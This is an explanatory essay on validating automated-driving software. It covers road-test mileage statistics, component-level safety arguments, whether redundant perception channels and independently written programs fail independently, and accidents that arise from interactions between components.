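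Putting testers in a different organisation doesn't guarantee that they will think differently. Partners at several contractual levels jointly decided to leave some of Ariane's variables unprotected. Their reasoning was hard for an outsider to find, because the source code contained no direct reference to it and the project had a great deal of documentation. If the specification omits the trajectory, an outside team testing against it may well omit the trajectory too. Outsiders are most useful when developers write down their assumptions and testers are free to look beyond the specification.

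### Do more modular programs have fewer defects?

The ideal experiment would have many teams build the same system, with half the teams building it from separate components, and then count the failures. Researchers have mostly had to compare existing programs, and the size of the effect varies widely between studies.

The largest estimate comes from a single company. In *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*, Sturtevant (2013) measured eight versions of a successful software firm's product. Differences in architectural complexity, which arises when a program lacks modules and hierarchy or when they break down, could account for threefold increases in defect density and 50 percent drops in developers' productivity. However, the most complex parts of a product may also perform the most difficult tasks, which could explain some of these differences.

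*An Empirical Study of Software Architectures' Effect on Product Quality* (Hansen, Jonasson and Neukirchen, 2011) made a much broader comparison, of 1,141 open-source Java projects, and found far less benefit. It measured the average number of classes (units of code) in each package, how strongly packages depended on one another, and how well they followed a common design rule about those dependencies. Among the 282 most mature projects, medium values on all three measures were associated with the lowest share of unresolved defects. Projects with about 15 to 20 classes per package did better than those with far fewer or far more, so finer division was not always an improvement.

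Together, the three measures explained only 4.3 percent of the variation between projects, or 7.4 percent among the mature ones. The share of unresolved defects is also an odd measure of quality, because it depends on how quickly developers close bug reports as well as on how many mistakes they make.

Studies of changes to existing software are more relevant to a carmaker planning an update. In *A Study on the Role of Software Architecture in the Evolution*, Kouroshfar, Mirakhorli and colleagues examined seven projects, including one industrial product. For six of the projects, they recorded which files developers changed together over three months, then counted the bug fixes to each file in the next three months. They controlled for file size in the open-source projects. Because few projects document their architecture reliably, the researchers used several automated methods to identify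 module boundaries.

With one of those methods, files with twice as many changes that crossed a module boundary had 1.2 to 2.3 times as many defects, depending on the project. The association between defects and changes within a module was much weaker, and in most of the projects it was not statistically significant. The pattern also held for the seventh project, Hadoop, whose main developers had confirmed its module boundaries. It reversed in two projects when the researchers treated only the largest packages as modules, and one of those packages contained nearly 65 percent of its project's files.

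Kouroshfar and colleagues suggest that developers usually know only a few modules well and have trouble foreseeing the effects of a change that involves several. Such changes may also simply be harder, so the boundaries themselves may not cause the difference. For a carmaker, the result is mildly encouraging if an update stays inside the pedestrian detector. It is a reason for more caution if the update also changes the format of the detector's messages, because the teams responsible for tracking, prediction and planning may then all have to change their code.

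## How much road testing could component tests replace?

A team that updates only its pedestrian detector would like to test only the detector. The amount of road testing this avoids depends on how far the whole car would otherwise have to drive, and measuring the rate of fatal crashes requires driving a very long distance.

### Why road testing takes so many miles

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $(1-r)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-rn}$ when $r$ is small. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below $r$ have to drive so far that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

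$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The figure of 4,602 demands from Bishop and colleagues comes from the same calculation.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, calculates that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

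This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. If the car were 20 percent safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of showing it. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles would be enough if none occurred during the test, and for reported crashes, 1.6 million.

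The required mileage also depends on which year's fatality rate is the benchmark. The failure-free test would have taken 173 million miles at the 1994 rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and 267 million at the 2015 rate of 1.12, which RAND gave in later testimony.

At the same speed, a fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in less than seven weeks, but a developer can hardly put 10,000 unproven cars on public roads to find out whether they are safe. Under the conservative rule that Littlewood and colleagues describe, the count also starts again after every change, so a team that updated its software monthly would never finish. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem by its established name, the "Approval Trap".

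### Splitting one rare event into three common ones

Decomposition offers a way out because a fatal crash usually requires several things to go wrong. Suppose a pedestrian steps out so close to the car that somebody will die unless the car brakes at once. The main perception software may miss the pedestrian. A fallback, such as a simple emergency brake with its own radar, may then fail too. The rate of harm is

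$$\lambda_{\text{harm}} = \lambda_{\text{scenario}} \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{fallback fails} \mid \text{scenario and miss})$$

If the scenario occurs once in 1,000 miles, perception misses one such pedestrian in 1,000, and the fallback fails in one of every 100 misses, then

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000} \text{ per mile.}$$

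Proving this rate directly takes about 300 million miles. By the same formula, $3/r$, the perception software would need to go about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and the fallback would need to handle about 300 misses without failing. A team could stage that many tests in weeks.

Component tests could reduce the total road testing only if testers can produce perception misses artificially. Collecting 3,000 pedestrian encounters in ordinary driving would take about 3 million miles, a hundredth of the direct test. But perception misses a pedestrian only once in a million miles, so waiting for the 300 real misses needed to measure the last factor would take 300 million miles, as many as the direct test.

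Testers could switch off the main perception software on a test track and send dummies into the road. This would show how often the fallback fails in the encounters they chose, but the formula requires the fallback's failure rate in encounters where the main perception software fails.

Suppose 2 of every 100 encounters happen in fog, where perception misses one pedestrian in 20 and the fallback fails half the time. In clear air, both always work. Averaged over all encounters, perception misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the fallback fails one time in 100, just as in the calculation above. But every miss happens in fog, where the fallback fails half the time, so the true rate is one death in 2 million miles, fifty times the calculated rate.

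Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They illustrate the potential reduction in testing with an example whose numbers they chose for clarity, not realism. A car has three sensors of different types and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If their failures are independent, at least two sensors are estimated to miss the same pedestrian about once in 91,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, so the component data seems to cut the testing by a factor of 100.

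Nearly all of that factor comes from the assumption of independence. The three counts do not show whether the second sensor's only miss happened in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's misses. If it did, the vote failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times as often as calculated. Even if no misses coincided, 1,000 successful votes only support 95 percent confidence that the vote fails in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues call the assumption a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for dependent performance. How far separately developed components fail independently has to be tested by experiment.

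### Combining the evidence

Each bound from a component test may also be wrong, and the chances of error can add up. If a team has 95 percent confidence in each of the perception and fallback bounds, it can claim only 90 percent confidence that both are right. Adding a third bound for the scenario rate, also at 95 percent, lowers the combined confidence to 85 percent.

Fixing this takes modestly more testing, because the required sample grows slowly with confidence. If the team has about 98.3 percent confidence in each of three bounds, it has 95 percent confidence overall. The number of failure-free trials required rises from 3,000 and 300 to about 4,100 and 410.

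Good components also often fail tests that allow no misses. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 2,000 has half the miss rate the example allows, but only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. A realistic test has to allow some misses and use a larger sample.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, work through a complete argument of this kind. Their car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road on which stationary objects sometimes appear. The perception software repeatedly estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the car brakes if an estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is longer than the stopping distance, so the software has several chances to detect the object in time. The car hits the object only if all of those estimates are too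 long to trigger braking.

Successive images of the same object look alike, so an error in one makes an error in the next more likely. The error probabilities therefore can't simply be multiplied. If the software gets five chances and each estimate is too long one time in ten, independent errors would lead to a collision with one object in 100,000. Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead assume the worst case, in which the errors coincide as much as possible. The collision probability is then no higher than the error probability of the best single estimate, which in this example is one in ten, the same as with a single chance.

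They also reverse the reasoning to show that a car is unsafe. Here they assume that the errors are independent, which favours the car. If the calculated collision rate is still too high, the team cannot blame an overly pessimistic analysis.

One example splits a limit of one collision per million kilometres, to be shown with 90 percent confidence, into limits of one object per 1,000 km and one perception failure per 1,000 objects. If both true rates are half of these limits and the team wants an 80 percent chance of passing each test, the team needs 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 km of road on which to count objects. A direct test of the collision limit would take about 2.3 million kilometres without a collision.

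Here too, the saving disappears if the team waits for natural encounters. With one object every 2,000 km, collecting 15,922 separate encounters would take almost 32 million kilometres, far more than the direct test. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest that perception data could come from laboratory experiments, but the argument then depends on how closely the laboratory's objects resemble those on the road.

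The road count also needs updating when conditions change. If objects appear twice as often on a new route, the collision rate doubles even though no component has changed. A new planner could also make the old scenario count invalid, because a planner that follows trucks closely may meet more fallen cargo at short range than one that keeps its distance.

The argument supports some reuse. Vaicenavicius and colleagues think a bound on distance errors could also be used in adaptive cruise control. But the perception test still depends on the rest of the car. If new brakes lengthen the stopping distance, the software has fewer chances to detect an object, and the team has to check whether its old samples still cover the right distances.

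Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe their car as greatly simplified. It can brake for no reason without causing harm, whereas a real car might be hit from behind. They expect many real hazards to come from rare combinations of conditions. They concede that brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for such a "perfect storm" when engineers do not understand well how the software works. This is a serious limitation for perception based on neural networks.

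### Fewer combinations to test

Amersbach and Hermann Winner of TU Darmstadt worked on a method meant to reduce the number of scenarios to test rather than the number of miles. *Functional Decomposition Approach* (Amersbach, 2020) divides the driving function into layers with defined interfaces and sets a pass criterion for each layer. It then identifies which conditions affect which layers and generates tests for each layer separately.

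Testing components separately can take fewer tests because some conditions directly affect only one component. The sun can blind a camera, for example, but a planner that receives only a list of objects does not use the sun's position. Suppose testers want to try 500 sun positions and 200 arrangements of traffic. Covering every combination would take 100,000 tests of the whole car. If the sun affected only perception and the arrangement of traffic affected only planning, 500 perception tests and 200 planning tests would be enough. The actual saving is smaller because many conditions affect more than one layer. Traffic, for instance, also hides pedestrians from the camera.

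Testers don't try every combination of conditions. They can instead choose a number $t$ and make sure that every combination of values for any $t$ conditions appears in at least one test. If a failure is caused by the combination of low sun, a wet road and a white truck, testing with $t = 3$ will find it, provided those three values are among the ones tested, but testing with $t = 2$ may miss it.

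The choice of $t$ makes an enormous difference. For nine motorway scenarios, the estimated number of test cases looks like this:

| Combinations covered | Whole car | Separate layers | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any 3 conditions | 6.8 million | 50,000 | about 130-fold |
| Any 10 conditions | 670 trillion | 31 trillion | about 20-fold |

With enough computers, a team could run 50,000 simulations overnight, but running 31 trillion would be infeasible, so the method helps most if failures require only a few conditions at once. In error reports from other fields, no failure required more than six conditions, but no comparable data existed for automated driving.

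The largest part of the reduction in tests depends on another untested assumption, that a single layer needs a lower $t$ than the whole car because it is simpler. Lowering $t$ by one cuts the number of tests roughly tenfold. Leaving out irrelevant conditions and sharing perception tests between similar scenarios each cut it only by about half, and for some values of $t$ they add tests. Amersbach puts the maximum reduction at two orders of magnitude and leaves the minimum necessary coverage to further research.

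Passing layer tests doesn't establish a failure rate. The tests might find one planning fault in a scenario that occurs once a day and another in a scenario that occurs once a century. To estimate the risk on the road, the team needs to know how often each scenario occurs. It also needs pass criteria that keep the car safe when every layer meets them, and engineers can introduce errors when they divide a scenario among the layers.

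### What each shortcut takes for granted

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving*. Most of the researchers worked at TU Darmstadt, and two worked at the supplier Continental, which funded the work. The team rated each method on whether its effect can be calculated, what threatens its validity, what it still needs before it can be used, and how much testers must know about the system's internals. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

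| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Allow for dangerous behaviour that causes no harm | The estimated chances of exposure, loss of control and injury are right, including any links between them |
| Split dangerous behaviour into a trigger and a response | Response data from earlier systems still applies to the new one |
| Take credit for redundant components | The components share no causes of failure, or the statistics account for them |
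| Accept lower confidence | The team has a good reason beyond saving money |
| Check results repeatedly and stop early | The statistical test uses limits at least as strict as the acceptable rate |
| Count earlier experience as evidence | The earlier system behaves like the new one, even after small software changes |
| Drive on unusually demanding routes | The routes really cause more failures, and the team can convert the results to normal traffic |
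| Estimate crashes from near misses | The measure of closeness to a crash suits the statistical theory |
| Replay recorded drives | The recordings match what the new car's sensors would have measured |
| Test selected scenarios | The selection covers what matters, and behaviour changes smoothly between the tested values |

The second and third methods rely most directly on separate components. Betschinske and colleagues rate both highly on whether their effect can be calculated, but give them more mixed ratings for validity. For redundancy, they recommend detailed knowledge of the system's internals, because a simplified model may leave out shared causes of failure. They also consider a fully independent second channel usually too expensive or undesirable for a complex function such as emergency braking. Redundancy can therefore reduce testing for only some parts of the function.

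Their example of a trigger and a response is an emergency brake that activates for no reason. The software first wrongly predicts a collision, and the decision logic then acts on the prediction. False predictions may be much more frequent than false braking, so testers can measure their rate sooner. But testers also need to know how often a false prediction leads to braking, and simulations showed that measuring this in road tests takes extra data. Recordings from older cars could supply that data if the old and new systems make similar false predictions. If the predictions differ, Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct the resulting figure.

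They conclude that none of the ten methods can fully replace road testing. Even scenario tests, which many researchers expect to dominate in future, will probably still need road data to check that the chosen scenarios cover what happens in traffic.

For updates, replaying recorded drives is the most practical of the ten, and it is already common in the industry. If only the software has changed and the replay is accurate, developers do not need a separate road test for every change during development. Adding a new sensor requires a full road test again, and moving an existing one can too, because its position affects what it detects. Replay also works better for testing a detector than a planner. A recording can show whether a new detector would have found a pedestrian, but if a new planner would have turned left where the recorded car went straight, the recording does not show what the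 car would have met after turning.

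## Do separately developed components fail independently?

The system in BMW's three-sensor example needs a hundredth of the usual testing only if the sensors miss different pedestrians. Developers of redundant components try to meet this condition by keeping teams apart or by giving each component a different kind of sensor. In the 1980s, when makers of aircraft and railway signals were starting to run several versions of critical programs side by side, researchers began testing whether separate teams are enough.

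### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other.

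Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each one, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1 percent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

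Some pairs were much worse than average. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program written in Irvine, California, failed on all of them, so it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

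Redundancy still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 700 inputs per million on average, while three programs voting by majority failed on about 40 per million. If the programs had failed independently, the majority vote would have failed on about 1 per million. Littlewood and colleagues also note that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular system.

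### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the multi-version method, and three of his former students argued that a more disciplined process would have produced a different result. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics objected to the classroom setting and to the lack of a required development method. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA had used students too, and that the UCLA programs with published failure rates were much less reliable than theirs. Experience did not seem to prevent coincident failures either. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none.

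Critics also said that 200 tests were too few, but the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and the 200 tests were only a screen. More testing might not have helped much. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. One plausible reason is that people who design tests make the same mistakes as people who write programs. A carmaker's component tests, even good ones, may therefore miss the faults that make redundant components fail together.

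The critics also thought that a six-page specification left too little room for programs to differ. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that it dictated many of the algorithms, which left even less room. Both programs were tiny by industrial standards, so neither side had good evidence on this point about large systems.

UCLA's strongest-looking evidence was that its programs contained very few identical faults. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that UCLA had tested for this. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, did test for it, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, that study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed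 independently.

Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* still described fault correlation as debatable, and Lyu was another of the original critics. Interest has also revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains. That removes the old objection about cost, but if one model writes every version, they may all contain the same mistake.

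### Why isolated teams still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that failures would coincide even if the teams were perfectly isolated, so the students' shared mistakes were not necessarily a result of poor isolation or similar training.

Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given job. For each input $x$, let the difficulty $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on it. Now pick two programs at random. On a known input, they fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of $\theta^2$ over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs:

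$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The term $(E[\theta])^2$ is the probability that both components fail if they fail independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, with $\theta = 0.1$, and the rest are easy, with $\theta = 0.0001$. Then

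$$E[\theta] = 0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011$$

$$E[\theta^2] = 0.01 \times 0.1^2 + 0.99 \times 0.0001^2 \approx 0.0001$$

If the two components failed independently, their joint failure rate would be $0.0011^2$, or about 1.2 in a million. The true rate is about 100 in a million, 83 times as high.

This happens because a failure is evidence that the input is hard. Before anyone runs the programs, there is a 1 percent chance that the next input is hard. If one program fails on it, that chance rises to 91 percent, and the probability that the other program also fails rises from 0.11 percent to about 9 percent. For a pedestrian detector, the hard inputs might be people in dark clothes at dusk, and detectors built by teams on different continents would both be more likely to miss them.

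The pair in this example still fails only an eleventh as often as a single program, so redundancy is worth having. But on an input that most programs would get wrong, a majority vote among three is more likely to be wrong than a single program.

The model cannot be used to calculate a number for a real car, because estimating $\theta$ would require many separately written versions of the same component, and a carmaker is unlikely to pay for more than two or three. But it does show that having separate teams develop components does not justify multiplying the components' failure rates to estimate how often they fail together.

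### Choosing methods that fail differently

A developer can do more than keep teams apart. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

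The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If it is zero, the pair does as well as independence predicts. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the pair does better than independence predicts.

Take two detectors with the numbers from the last example, so that each finds 1 percent of inputs hard. The result depends almost entirely on how many of those hard inputs they share:

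| Hard inputs in common | Joint failures per million inputs | Compared with independence |
|---|---:|---|
| All | 100 | 83 times as many |
| One in ten | 10 | 8 times as many |
| None | 0.2 | about a sixth as many |

A camera might perform poorly at dusk and a radar beside a metal guardrail, which would be close to the bottom row. But if heavy rain is hard for both and makes up just a tenth of each detector's hard inputs, the pair performs much worse than independence predicts. Each detector's miss rate in component tests would be the same in all three rows.

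Negative covariance is possible but hard to rely on. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it appeared in one rather contrived experiment with planted errors, while the data from the 27 programs gave a positive value. The calculation also needed dozens of programs, which no real project will have.

If one development method produces much less reliable programs than another, two versions written with the better method may fail together less often than one version written with each. Boeing decided against multiple software versions for its 777 because, to keep the versions independent, it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use multiple versions, but the certification of its aircraft did not depend on them.

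### Mobileye's case for separate sensor channels

The supplier Mobileye makes the most ambitious use of independence in automated driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. They calculate that demonstrating this rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles.

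Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore treat planning and sensing separately. For planning, they propose formal rules, such as minimum safe distances, and aim to prove that a car following them never causes a crash. For sensing, they rely on recorded data, because the perception system's output has little effect on what the sensors measure. They also require that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any object. On this basis, they estimate that they need around 100,000 hours of data, compared with a billion hours for a direct test.

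Independence can produce a saving of that size. If each of two channels fails in one hour out of 32,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the $3/r$ rule, testers need about 95,000 failure-free hours to support each channel's failure rate, and they can use the same recordings for both.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for two channels that can each drive the car, one using only radar and lidar and the other using neither. Conventional software combines camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the road. The sensors overlap, but the software needs all of them, so mud on the camera lens can spoil the whole picture. With two channels, the one using radar and lidar could keep driving.

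There is reason to expect a camera detector and a radar or lidar detector to share fewer failures than two camera detectors, because mud may not affect both sensors in the same way and they measure distance differently. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different sensors mainly reduces shared physical failures and does not guarantee that design faults in the software are independent. For example, if both teams receive a specification that leaves out people in wheelchairs, both detectors may miss them even in perfect weather.

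Some tasks also have no real second channel. For example, neither radar nor lidar can read the colour of a traffic light. Both channels usually feed the same planner, so their independence does not protect against the planner's faults.

The car also needs a rule for when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, it responds to the false alarms of both, so two channels that each report a nonexistent pedestrian once in 1,000 km will make the car brake unnecessarily almost twice in that distance. If it brakes only when both agree, a miss by either one can cause a collision. The low joint failure rate applies only under the first rule, so a developer who relaxes that rule to make the ride smoother also weakens the safety argument.

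### How often do perception errors coincide?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examined how much independence is needed for this kind of saving, and how much neural networks actually provide. They measured dependence with a correlation coefficient, $\rho$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. If two channels each fail with a small probability $p$, then

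$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx p^2 + \rho p$$

Dividing by $p$ gives the probability that one channel fails when the other does, which is about $p + \rho$. If each channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and $\rho$ is 0.01, the backup misses about 1 percent of the pedestrians that the main channel misses. That is about 100 times the rate expected if the channels failed independently.

The effect on testing is just as large. In their most favourable scenario, testing perception directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

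Gottschalk and colleagues then trained pairs and groups of small networks to recognise letters, digits and everyday objects, and varied how much the networks had in common:

| What differed | Correlation between errors |
|---|---:|
| Only the network design, the starting values or both | 0.71–0.74 |
| The training images, with or without other differences | 0.57–0.66 |
| The angle from which each network saw a digit | about 0.25 |

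Separate training data helped more than a different network design, and a different view helped most. This fits the idea that networks fail on the same images because some images are hard, since a digit that is unreadable from one side may be clear from another. None of the values came near 0.01. Five letter-recognition networks, each about 91 percent accurate, were all wrong on about 4 percent of images. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only a few images in a million.

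The researchers also trained the networks to make different mistakes. A mild version of this training raised the accuracy of a pair by almost one percentage point. But pushing the correlation below 0.3 reduced the average accuracy of the individual networks from 91 to 72 percent, so a developer who only minimised the correlation would get two inaccurate detectors that make different mistakes.

These were simple images, and the networks misclassified at least 9 percent of them, whereas a car's detector should fail far more rarely. Five views of a digit are also more like five cameras than like a camera and a radar. The results are therefore poor evidence for the correlation in a real car, which could be much lower, but they are a reason not to assume that separate training makes errors independent. If the correlation in a car were 0.25, the backup would miss about a quarter of the pedestrians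 that the main channel missed, so adding it would reduce missed pedestrians only fourfold.

### What would justify a claim of independence?

A developer who wants to multiply two channels' miss rates needs to know what share of the pedestrians missed by one channel are also missed by the other. Testing each channel alone cannot measure this, because both must observe the same encounters. The pedestrians' true positions must also come from a source other than the two channels. If people label the recordings from the camera images, they may also miss a person hidden by darkness, in which case the joint miss will not be counted.

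The developer also has to define a miss by its effect on driving. A camera channel might lose a pedestrian for half a second, and the radar-lidar channel might lose the same pedestrian for the next half second. The two channels never fail at the same instant, but the planner may still not have a steady track for long enough to brake in time. A sensible definition would count a joint failure whenever the car gets no usable detection in time to stop.

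The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. As with the fallback brake in the earlier road-testing example, waiting for enough natural misses by one channel to check the other can take as much driving as a direct test. Gottschalk and colleagues similarly conclude that proving the correlation is low enough to treat the channels as independent takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

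A weaker claim needs less data. If the backup catches all of 300 camera misses, the team can be 95 percent confident that it misses less than 1 percent of what the camera misses. The team can collect those misses faster by driving at dusk, in rain and in fog, then weighting the results by how common each condition is. It should also measure the overlap within each condition, because sorting by difficulty does not necessarily remove the dependence. When Gottschalk and colleagues grouped images by how uncertain the networks were, ordinary training still left correlations of 0.23 or more in every group.

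An update to one channel can invalidate an earlier measurement of how often both channels fail together. Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the radar-lidar channel misses 1 percent of those, so both channels miss the same one in 100,000. The camera team then trains a new detector on labels generated automatically from lidar data. The new detector misses only one pedestrian in 2,000 and passes its component test. But its training labels leave out the people lidar tends to miss, so the radar-lidar channel now misses 10 percent of the pedestrians the camera misses. Both channels now miss the same one in 20,000, five times as many as before the update.

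## Why can a car fail when every component meets its specification?

The retrained camera detector passed its component test but made the car less safe. Engineers looking for a broken component would not have found one. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses the term "component interaction accidents" for accidents in which nothing breaks.

Her main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its software had to switch off the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs signalled touchdown. In the most likely account, the legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as specified.

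Engineers consider a component to have failed when it does not meet its specification. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed. By the same reasoning, a planner that brakes as soon as it receives a track has not failed, even if the track arrives too late. The car has still suffered a systematic failure, because the fault lies in its design.

Leveson's book concludes that "safety is a system property, not a component property". Reliable components do not guarantee a safe car, nor are they always necessary for one. For example, a shuttle that stops gently at the roadside whenever its lidar drops out may be unreliable but still fairly safe.

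Separate teams can create the same problem. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The ramp there did not fit the ship, so crews lowered the bow with ballast water. The first officer, under pressure to keep to the schedule, left the doors to a colleague, who was asleep. The designers had left the car deck undivided so that vehicles could drive on and off easily, but this also let water spread across it. The people responsible for ships, harbours and timetables made decisions that suited their own work without knowing how those decisions would combine.

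Leveson's *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* traces almost all software-related accidents of the preceding two decades to flawed requirements. In one, a computer raised an F-16's landing gear on the runway when a test pilot commanded it, because the requirements did not include checking whether the aircraft was on the ground. The paper supports its claim with examples, mostly from aircraft, and gives no count. The loss of Ariane 5 fits the pattern, but a few well-known accidents cannot establish what share of a car's failures come from its requirements.

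### A van caught in a loop

Alice, a Ford van, had this kind of interaction failure in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless vehicles. Fifty students and researchers had spent 15 months on the van, which ran 48 programs. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) write in *Safety-Critical Systems* that the team tested each component separately against "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the others.

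Three sensible features caused the problem. The steering interface limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the hardware. An obstacle-avoidance component braked hard if the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path. After each of these stops, the path planner generated a new path.

During a sharp left turn into traffic, the van, Alice, could not steer quickly enough to follow its path. It strayed, so the obstacle-avoidance component slowed it down. To complete the merge, the planner then produced an even sharper turn, which the slower van could not follow either. As this cycle repeated, Alice stuttered in the middle of a busy intersection and came close to a collision, and the organisers disqualified it.

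This is strong evidence that testing components separately can miss a dangerous interaction. But it does not favour testing only the complete vehicle, because the team had driven Alice for more than 300 miles and run hours of simulations without seeing the fault.

*UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides on system safety, lists assumptions that make it valid to analyse components one at a time, including that there are no feedback loops and that interactions can be examined in pairs. Alice met neither assumption, because its failure was a feedback loop that needed the planner, the obstacle-avoidance component and the steering limit together. The planner and the obstacle-avoidance component would probably have worked well together if the steering had moved freely. The steering limit would still have made the van miss its path without automatic braking, but the van would not have slowed further.

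Two functions can also conflict without a loop. *Safety Critical Design Process (& ISO 26262)* (Mezic, Boesch and colleagues, 2011) describes a case in which the car ahead speeds up to avoid a merging vehicle. Adaptive cruise control speeds up the following car to keep pace, while collision avoidance tries to slow it down for the merging vehicle. Each function may be safe by itself, but somebody has to decide which one takes priority.

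### Dividing a safety goal among components

"No collisions" is a goal for a car, but a brake cannot measure collisions. It works with pressure and wheel speed, so engineers have to translate the goal into subgoals that each component can meet. *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies* (Black and Koopman, 2008) proposes a method for this. *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems* (Black and Koopman, 2009) mathematically defines goals that engineers can compose from subgoals and emergent goals, which are hard to divide this way.

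Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, summarises their idea in a form that we can write as

$$G \iff g_1 \land g_2 \land \dots \land g_n \land X$$

Here $G$ is the safety goal, each $g$ is one component's subgoal, and $X$ is whatever else has to be true for $G$ to be met. The engineers try to make $X$ as small as possible. If they could remove it, testing the subgoals would be enough.

Suppose the brakes must deliver full force within a tenth of a second of a request, and the steering must hold the commanded angle to within one degree. Both can meet these requirements and the car can still slide out of its lane, because braking hard in a bend may need more grip than the tyres have. $X$ then includes the condition that the tyres can supply both forces at once, and neither the brake team nor the steering team is responsible for that condition.

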